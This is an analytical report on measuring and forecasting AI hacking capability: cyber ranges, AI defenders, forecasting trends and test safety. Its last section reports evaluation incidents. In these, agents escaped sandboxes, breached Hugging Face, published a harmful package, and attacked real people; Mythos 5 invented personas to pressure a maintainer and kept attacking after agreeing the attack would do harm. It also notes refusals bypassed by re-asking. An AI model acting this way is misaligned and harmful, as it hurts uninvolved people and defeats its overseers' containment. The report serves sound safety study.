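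The twelve successes are therefore strong evidence about what the models can do from a foothold inside this network, but weak evidence about whether they could get through its outer defences. Many organisations plan for an intruder to eventually get a foothold, usually through a deceived employee, so the evidence about what the models can do from inside is still useful to them. AISI will fix the router and test the models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The router mistake is realistic, because a specialist team spent months on a small network and still left a setting wrong, and most companies have larger networks and less time.

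The most serious limit is that no security team took part. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI read the alarms or responded to them. A run of median length that started at 6 pm would have finished before 9:30 the next morning, so a company whose security staff work office hours might have missed nearly all of it. Staff on duty around the clock would have had 15 hours to notice the attack, but whether they would have depends on how stealthy the models are, which the test did not measure.

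AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets where the rest of Windows cannot read them. The machines also lacked the latest patches, since their software dated from before September 2026 and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Measuring how much either condition helped the model would require running the range again with the protections on and the patches installed. The missing patches are the smaller concern for realism, because many organisations are two months behind on patching.

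The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result applies only to attackers who get past those safeguards or use an equally capable open-weight model. The NCSC expects open-weight models this capable to appear during 2027.

Other differences between Zero Energy and a real company's network could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy's network is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. An attacker would need different skills against those services, and their providers might spot the attack. But legacy systems and real users who can be deceived usually help an intruder, and Zero Energy had neither.

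The goal was also narrow, since it required recovering only one administrator's password data. Copying the company's research or halting its work might set off further alarms. This limitation weakens the result only somewhat, because an intruder with full administrative control has usually done the difficult part.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This reasonably describes the models' ability, apart from the head start that the router gave them. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. But the result is not a minimum for the danger to a particular company, because the success rate could be well below 74% with the missing protections switched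 on and a competent team watching. No test has yet measured how much lower it could be.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC official who cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation, still thought it significant. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The forecast is hard to check, because "perhaps likely" is not on the official probability scale and the share could be 1% or 40%. His reason for it is more persuasive. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If a model can get through that network's controls, companies with weaker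 controls can't count on them to keep it out.

According to Diario TI, Haigh also believed that defenders could detect such attacks, but said detection helps only if they react in time. Most of his advice was familiar, but he also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to review it.

### Ranges with AI defenders

Hiring human security teams for dozens of 15-hour runs is expensive, so some researchers have used AI agents as the defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

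The defenders could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs and cut off machines. They also had large advantages. On the two more realistic networks at the bottom of the table, they knew the layout, had the administrators' passwords and started work 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Network | Defence | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one-hour limit | None | 6 of 6 flags |
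| | One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| | An agent on every machine, or one in charge of all | No flags |
| 30 machines, one-hour limit | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| | An agent on every machine, or one in charge of all | No flags |
| Company network | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12 h 9 min |
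| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Health-care provider and government agency | None | 16 machines in about 48 h, over several sessions |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | No machines in 6 h 53 min |
| | alias2-mini | No machines in 4 h 39 min |

On the two smaller networks, the defender's success depended heavily on which machines it covered. An agent that guarded a single machine achieved little, because the attacker went through an identical machine next to it. A single agent with control of every machine stopped the attacker completely, for $1.31 to $6.41 in model fees. In one run on the 30-machine network, the attacker captured 21 flags against a lone defender, one more than with no defender. The defender is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the difference gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

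The agents got a perfect score on the larger network by blocking everyone, including the attacker, which made every server unreachable. A hospital defended this way would have kept its records safe but been unable to use them.

On the company network, Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attacker needed but still lost. It changed every user's password but left the factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the new ones. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own computer in the fourth hour. Its early detection didn't help because it didn't respond correctly, which is a good reason for testers to record both detection and response.

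The defence of the health-care provider and the government agency was the clearest success. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent six more hours looking for a way round and found none. But comparing this result with the undefended network overstates the defence's effect, because the attacker there had about 48 hours to take over 16 machines. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, it took over only three. The fairer comparison for the shorter defended run is therefore three machines against none. However, the testers stopped both defended runs because the attacker had run out of approaches to try, so more time might not have changed the outcome.

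The smaller model also kept the attacker out of all the machines, but its own actions apparently contributed little. It put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the result to the strong passwords and limits on login attempts already in place. Judged by the score alone, the two defenders would have seemed equally good.

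The study's summary states that defenders cut the attacker's success rate to between 0 and 55%. That range excludes the weaker set-ups, including the lone guards and the company network where the smaller model made no difference. On the two more realistic networks, each defender also had only one run, and one result is compatible with almost any true success rate. Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, conducted the study with the company that supplied those two networks. To their credit, they describe the product's failures in detail.

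Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful as models improve, because the defender improves along with the attacker. Earlier contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time offer some support, since researchers found no significant difference between the two sides. A test that never becomes too easy would be valuable to AISI, because the two Astra models beat Zero Energy the first time it was used.

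When attackers and defenders both improve, a test score can stay level while the danger grows for anyone whose defences have not improved, such as a local council still using last year's monitoring software. A government would therefore want to test each new attacking model against at least one fixed defender that represents an ordinary organisation. It could use the strongest available defender in separate runs to find out what better protection would achieve.

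### Automated cycles of attack and repair

AI agents can also find and fix weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them. Liu and colleagues built a loop in which one agent attacks a web application and another repairs it. The attacker gets up to 30 turns. If it breaks in, it writes a report explaining how to reproduce the attack. The defender uses the report and the application's source code to find the fault, writes a patch and restarts the application to check that it still works. If the repair fails, the defender may try again up to three times. The attacker then attacks the patched version.

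The most useful part of this design for other testers is its scoring. For each attempted repair, Liu and colleagues record whether the attack still succeeds and whether the application still does its job. They then calculate:

- **True defence success rate:** the share of cases in which the attack fails and the application works.
- **Fake defence success rate:** the share in which the attack fails only because the repair has broken the application.

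Suppose an agent repairs ten applications and the attacker can no longer break into nine of them, but three of those nine no longer load. A tester who counted only blocked attacks would report a 90% success rate. The true rate is 60%, because only six applications are both protected and still load, and the fake rate is 30%. By this standard, the complete protection of the 30 machines in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had a fake rate of 100%.

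Liu and colleagues report that the loop makes repairs more successful, which is plausible because a working attack shows the repairer exactly what to fix. As a test of security, the loop has two weaknesses. The first is that a patch may stop only the reported attack and leave a close variant open, although the attacker's next attempt gives some protection against this. The second is harder to remove. Each model in these experiments, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, played both sides, so a flaw that the model cannot find will survive every round and the loop will end with a clean result. GPT-5.6 Sol would have given Zero Energy such a result, but GPT-6 Astra would have broken in. An organisation that uses this method should attack its systems with several different models and repeat the exercise when a stronger one comes out.

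The experiments also leave out much of the difficulty of repairing real software. The defender could restart the application at any time and quickly test whether it worked. A payment system connects to hundreds of others, and a mistake may not show up until the end of the month. Few operators would let an agent patch such a system without a person's approval, and the measured repair time should include the wait for that approval.

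### Tests on real systems

A simulation leaves out whatever its builders forgot, so defenders also need to test the systems they run. The mildest way to use AI for this is to search for misconfigurations, which are insecure settings in software that otherwise works, such as a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open. In July 2026, AISI's engineers described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* how they used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the cloud platform AISI uses for its own research.

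The owner of a system can let a model read the settings without allowing it to change anything, so a search for misconfigurations need not put services at risk. Such a search also suits a kind of mistake that people overlook, as AISI's reviewers did with the router in Zero Energy. Every confirmed misconfiguration is a real weakness that the owner can fix, but a short list may mean either a secure platform or a poor search. The owner can tell these apart by planting some harmless mistakes beforehand and counting how many the model finds. If it finds nine out of ten, the owner has some reason to trust it when it reports nothing else. A list of bad settings also doesn't show whether an attacker could combine them to reach something valuable, or whether anybody would notice.

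An organisation needs a simulated attack on its live systems to test whether its defences hold. Under the NCSC's Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, companies approved by the NCSC act as a realistic attacker and test whether the organisation can prevent, detect and respond to the intrusion. This differs from an ordinary penetration test, in which testers list as many weaknesses as they can find in a given system. An adversary simulation also tests the staff who handle the alarms, and can show that an alarm went off but nobody had the authority to act on it.

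Each report helps the company tested, but the scheme would be more useful to a government if the NCSC collected the four times listed earlier from every exercise, with the names removed. The NCSC could then say how long British hospitals or water companies typically take to notice an intruder and shut them out, and compare those times with how fast AI agents move. No such figures are public. They would turn Haigh's "some share" of company networks into something closer to an estimate.

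AI agents can already carry out such tests on large live networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a trial in which ARTEMIS, a system of several agents, examined a university network of about 8,000 machines and did better than nine of ten human participants. That network has several hundred times as many machines as The Last Ones. The comparison with people is also useful because organisations already pay people to do this work. But the participants were competing as testers with permission, so they didn't need to hide. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the university could have stopped the agents.

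Alex Hornberger, a technical director at the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency, warned that scheduled red-team exercises can become compliance drills that capture an organisation's security at one moment, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. He wants continuous testing instead. Networks change every week, and a control that worked in March may fail by June because somebody added an exception for a new supplier. Cheap AI agents allow frequent testing by organisations that could never have afforded a red team every month.

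Continuous testing has its own risks. Chris Cardran of the software company Splunk said at the same event that a person should stay involved, because some automated tests and responses could do damage. Staff may also assume that any strange activity is part of the test. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving one or two people a quick way to check whether an intruder is part of the test, and having everyone else respond as if it were a real attack.

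### Live tests and simulations compared

The two methods fail in different places.

| Question | Simulation | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular control make a difference? | Yes, if testers run the attack with and without it | Seldom, because owners won't switch off protection on a working system |
| How often does the attack succeed? | Testers can reset the network and repeat the attack many times | Usually one attempt, on a network that keeps changing |
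| Will this organisation's staff notice and respond in time? | Only as far as the stand-in defenders resemble them | Yes, for the staff on duty and the attack they faced |
| Does this network have weaknesses nobody knew about? | Only those that the copy shares | It can find some, but finding none proves little |
| What happens if the attacker reaches the end? | Testers can let the attack run its course | Testers have to stop before they cause harm |

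A red team on a hospital's network can show that it can reach the machines that control the ventilators, but it must stop there. Finding out whether the wards could keep working through an attack takes a simulation or a planned drill. But a cyber range will not reveal that the hospital's night shift has been ignoring an alarm since a software update made it go off every hour.

Live tests and range exercises are most useful when the results of one guide the other. A live test finds a weakness, such as a supplier's account with too much access. Testers reproduce it on a range, try several fixes against repeated attacks, and choose the one that works without breaking anything. A second live test then shows whether the organisation has applied the fix correctly.

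The obvious next simulation is Zero Energy with the router repaired and a human security team on duty. Twenty runs with the team and 20 without would probably be enough to detect a drop in the attacker's success rate from near certainty to about half. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the model fees would total about $6,700. The team would cost far more, because 20 runs of median length amount to about 300 hours of watching and each shift needs more than one person. AISI could save some of this money by ending a run as soon as the team locked the attacker out.

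## Preparing for models that do not exist yet

A flawless repeat of Zero Energy would still cover only the models of late 2026. A hospital that installs a new network next year may still be using it in 2032, when attackers will have models that nobody can test today. Testers therefore have to use current models to learn about future attackers. They can measure how fast models improve and extend the trend, or help a current model until it performs as a later one might. They can also build tests that current models should fail, so that the first success serves as a warning.

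### How AISI measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI calculates it using a set of short hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks and works out how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's own and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

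The method comes from the nonprofit METR. It assumes that a model's chance *p* of solving a task of length *t* follows a curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*b* equals one quarter. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so two reports on the same model can give horizons that differ fourfold and still be consistent.

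Saturated tasks give very uncertain horizons because, if a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, its results show no clear decline from which to estimate the curve's *h*. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

A model's horizon is more useful for comparing it with other models than for predicting how it will do on a particular job. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard, so a model with a 16-minute horizon can't necessarily replace an expert for 16 minutes.

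### Extending the trend

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow about 2.8 times, to 45 minutes, at the first rate and about 5.9 times, to 94 minutes, at the second.

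METR and Lyptus Research have made similar estimates. METR measures software engineering, a broader skill. Lyptus, an AI safety firm, measured hacking with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
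| AISI, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The choice of starting date probably explains part of AISI's revision. Its 2025 trend went back to early 2023, when models could only manage tasks under ten minutes. Lyptus Research also gets a much shorter doubling time when it leaves out the early years. Progress therefore seems to have sped up around 2024, rather than suddenly between November and February. AISI's trends report had also called eight months an "estimated upper bound", so anyone who planned on it as the most likely figure was using the slow end of the estimate.

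The 4.7-month figure does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure is less reliable for long tasks, because AISI has few measurements of how long people take to complete its six longest tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

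A modest error in the doubling time produces a large error in the forecast after several years. Between the publication of the British plan for public services and April 2029, the tasks that models can complete would become about 30 times as long if their length doubled every eight months, and about 300 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. Extending the trend is reasonable for a year ahead, but over three years it shows little more than the direction of change.

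### Making a present model perform like a later one

The simplest substitute for a better model is an existing one with a larger token budget. This simulates a future in which computing is cheaper and attackers can afford longer attempts. According to AISI, its joint experiments with Irregular, the security company that assessed GPT-6 Astra, showed that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do on cyber tasks.

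On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in ordinary runs and 15.6 in extended ones, according to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unofficial summary of AISI's results. Letting the model run longer therefore took it 59% further. Its best single run reached 22 steps, which was the average for Mythos Preview two months later. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that testers should treat a model's best run as a sign of what the next model will do routinely.

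Token budgets also affect how fast frontier models appear to improve, and this apparent rate changed when AISI raised its limits. The newest models gain the most from extra tokens, so a small fixed budget hides part of their improvement. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models can be compared, but a serious attacker has no reason to stay within it. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit.

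More tokens don't help a model that can't find the idea a task requires. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI could test how well larger budgets predict what later models can do by giving GPT-5.6 Sol several times its original budget on Zero Energy. If Sol succeeded, AISI could have anticipated the Astra models' abilities by using a larger budget. If Sol still failed, testers would know that a new generation can do things that no affordable budget for an earlier model would have revealed.

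Testers can also have an expert help the model when it gets stuck. The expert supplies judgement that a later model may have, and the pair also resembles a skilled attacker who uses AI today. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, hints about the location and type of the flaws roughly doubled the best system's success on web applications. An expert who helps too much may end up doing the work. To limit this, testers can write the hints before the run and count how many the model needs. A model that needs fewer hints is probably closer to succeeding by itself.

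Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows what an attacker who got past them could do, but removing them doesn't make the model more skilled. Safeguards matter little for open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Testing AI agents offline is safer, but it may understate what a future attacker could do, because the agents can't look up documentation or download software. OpenAI says AISI allowed internet access in some earlier tests so that agents could find their own tools, as an attacker's agents would. Agents then acted against real people and organisations, and AISI ran the Zero Energy tests offline, according to Mathur.

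Testing unreleased models gives the most direct view of what is coming, but little warning. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, according to Diario TI, so the government had a few days' notice at most. The public had none, because AISI didn't publish its results until 1 December. The version that testers receive may also be weaker than a later one, as happened with Mythos Preview. Governments would have more time if developers let them test models during training.

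### Tests meant to outlast current models

A test gives early warning only if models can't yet pass it. Irregular built one, called FrontierCyber, from real software and hardware with their normal defences switched on. Every run has the same starting configuration and goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how each challenge's difficulty is predicted before any model tries it, then adjusted based on how models perform. The published score is the success rate with whichever scaffold (the software around the model) worked best. This partly accounts for the gains attackers get from better software.

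Irregular reported these results for two OpenAI models released about two months apart:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates rose sharply in the lower three bands. In separate tests that require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

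The predictions of difficulty were less accurate. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Each band may contain too few challenges for these differences to mean much, but people may also be poor judges of what a model will find difficult, which matters because how long a test stays useful depends on that judgement.

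Neither model has yet solved any of the seven challenges in the elite band, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Gooding. This is good evidence that strong protection still stopped GPT-6 Astra on some products. These results are hard to compare with those from Zero Energy, a network AISI also calls hardened, because it ran without some Windows protections and recent patches.

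A score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to passing. Sol and Astra both scored zero in the elite band, although Astra was clearly better in every other band. Evaluators therefore need tests of increasing difficulty, including some that the best model passes about half the time, and they need to record its partial progress on the tests it fails.

### Lead time

Lead time, which AISI calls "preparation time", runs from the first test that shows an ability until attackers can get that ability through an open-weight model. AISI estimates it by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates.

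The best open-weight model in AISI's mid-2026 comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The short-task result was the same when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

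A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models have come closer in ability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On these figures, open models are about as far behind in ability as before, but the whole field is moving faster. The number of months matters more to defenders, because patching a hospital's computers takes as long as it did in 2025.

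OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models follow at the usual distance, they will match it on these dates:

| Assumed lag | Open-weight match | Time after AISI published its Zero Energy results |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 | About 1 month |
| 7 months | April 2027 | About 4 months |
| 10 months, the longest in 2025 | July 2027 | About 7 months |

Testing and publication had already taken up more than two months of the lead time, so an organisation that first heard of the ability on 1 December might have only until January to prepare. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, which is consistent with all three rows and also with a lag of more than a year.

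Some attackers won't have to wait, because they may get past a closed model's safeguards or buy illicitly resold access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go to a limited set of organisations first and to all paying users within days, so the restriction added almost no lead time.

### Why harder tasks may have a longer lag

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, shows that the lag depends on the task. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By average number of steps, it roughly matched Opus 4.6, which was then five months old.

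Kimi K3 was much further behind at exploiting flaws. The Decoder reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The lag on this task was still growing in July, because no open model in the comparison had caught up with even the first closed model to succeed.

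The comparison is limited because the closed models ran without their usual safeguards, and because Kimi K3's overall rating is based on ExploitBench alone, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

One possible reason for the gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output. The Decoder suggests this may explain Kimi K3's results. If so, open models would quickly learn whatever closed models do for the public, but would be slower to learn exploits, because safeguards are supposed to stop closed models from producing them.

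AISI also warns that its measured lag of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Zero Energy is harder still, and the lag was already longer on ranges than on short tasks, so an open-weight model may not match GPT-6 Astra until after April. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only a month after CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported the five-country warning that advanced hacking models were "months away" from the public. Counting on a long lag is the riskier mistake because it leaves a network unprotected if the lag is short, while preparing too early mostly means spending money sooner than necessary.

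### The record of forecasts

According to Engadget, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved it in every completed run. AISI began building harder ranges after its April report on Mythos Preview, and Zero Energy took five months to build, so it is unlikely to have been ready before September. GPT-6 Astra may already have been public when AISI finished it.

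AISI's prediction is partly excusable because it concerned the network AISI meant to build, and the misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position. Perhaps neither Astra model would have succeeded from outside. But the router doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same range while its successor always did.

AISI kept raising its forecasts, but progress during 2026 was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A well-calibrated forecaster should be too high about as often as too low. When every correction goes in the same direction, the next forecast should allow for the same error.

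Lists of what models can't do have also gone out of date quickly. On 30 March 2026 the NCSC wrote that no public model could complete a simulated company attack from start to finish, and that performance fell sharply in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and in operations that required managing several processes at once. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones the following month. By the autumn, the Astra models were working through network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography to break into Zero Energy.

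Some forecasts have done much better. In early 2025, a group of AI security researchers extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The prediction was largely right, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. The forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, argues that recent models continue long-term trends rather than marking a sudden jump.

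That forecast did succeed, but it was easier than AISI's. It predicted the average score on hundreds of tasks that models were already attempting, and the score could not rise above 100%. AISI had to predict when a model would first get through a network that none had tried. Average performance can improve smoothly while success on a particular attack comes suddenly, because an attack that needs 30 steps fails until the model can do all 30. The forum's argument also fits poorly with AISI's finding that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its trends in hacking ability.

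The Straits Times reported that AISI now sees "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. Continued acceleration is a sensible starting assumption for 2027, but eight months of unusually fast progress isn't enough to predict how long it will last.

### How much safety margin to plan for

Planners shouldn't treat a defence as safe just because every current model fails against it, since the next release may succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successor, released about two months later, did.

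Each piece of work also has to fit within the lead time. Four to seven months is enough to patch most software, protect administrators' accounts and practise a response, but not to replace a hospital's network or pass a law. If a government waits for a test to demonstrate the danger before starting a two-year job, it will finish more than a year too late. It has to start these longer jobs on weaker signs, such as one success in ten runs, a success that required a very large budget, or a model that needed only a few hints.

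The size of past forecasting errors is a reasonable guide to how early to be ready. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend. A cautious planner would draw the trend using the 4.7-month doubling time and, if it suggests that attackers will have a given ability in 18 months, aim to be ready in 11. This rule of thumb is based mainly on one model, and planners should revise it as more results come in.

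A larger safety margin costs more, and planning for the worst imaginable model would justify almost any expense. In Irregular's elite challenges, some well-protected products still resisted the best model it tested, which is a reason for restraint. Extra spending makes most sense where being late would do the most harm, and on measures that don't depend on guessing a model's ability, such as being able to disconnect a system quickly.

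AISI could also make its forecasts easier to use by publishing, before introducing each new range, the probability that a model will solve it within six months and within a year. After ten or twenty forecasts, planners could check whether events AISI called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time, and set their margins accordingly.

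## Running dangerous tests safely

Good forecasts depend on testing each new model soon after it appears, and these tests become more dangerous as models improve. An evaluator tells an agent to break into a network, switches off the safeguards that might make it refuse, and may connect it to the internet to give it the same resources as a real attacker. If the agent picks the wrong target, the evaluator has launched a real cyberattack. The usual protection is a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits a model's access to outside systems. In July and August 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed that agents under test had acted against outsiders.

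### AISI's incident in July 2026

From 25 to 28 July, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
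|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A single agent took most of the actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer, who rejected the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and that its replies made him doubt his conclusion until he examined the code again.

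AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Even without damage to any system, people who had never agreed to take part in a government test had to spend time defending against it.

AISI learned of the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun as early as 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

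### What caused the behaviour

AISI initially attributed the behaviour partly to its own set-up. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. But some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

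In its October investigation, AISI examined whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the simulation. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model would carry out an attack even after agreeing that it would do harm.

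AISI concluded that the model showed "motivated reasoning", a bias towards conclusions that let it carry on with the task. Ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, but when Mythos 5 wrongly justified its actions, it always mistook real targets for simulated ones. The model may have had some reason to doubt the edited summaries, because they were also part of a test. That doubt could explain why it kept attacking, but not why it continued after agreeing that the attack would be harmful.

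Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the record, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs restarted from that point, not to new runs, but the comparison still suggests that the choice of model makes a large difference. Avoiding Mythos 5 would not remove the danger, however. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

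These results are a strong argument against relying on written instructions to contain an agent. An explicit ban might work better than a statement that the target is real, but testers need a barrier that works even if the agent violates the ban.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face also happened during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. Unlike AISI, OpenAI had tried to keep the models offline, but they exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

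The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes these figures to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion in mid-July without knowing which model caused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

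Two days after OpenAI identified its models as the cause, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents across six of them. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models online. One model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded it within about an hour, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

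Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this low rate is not very reassuring because Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic (2026) checked them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, that its routine checks had not caught in seven months.

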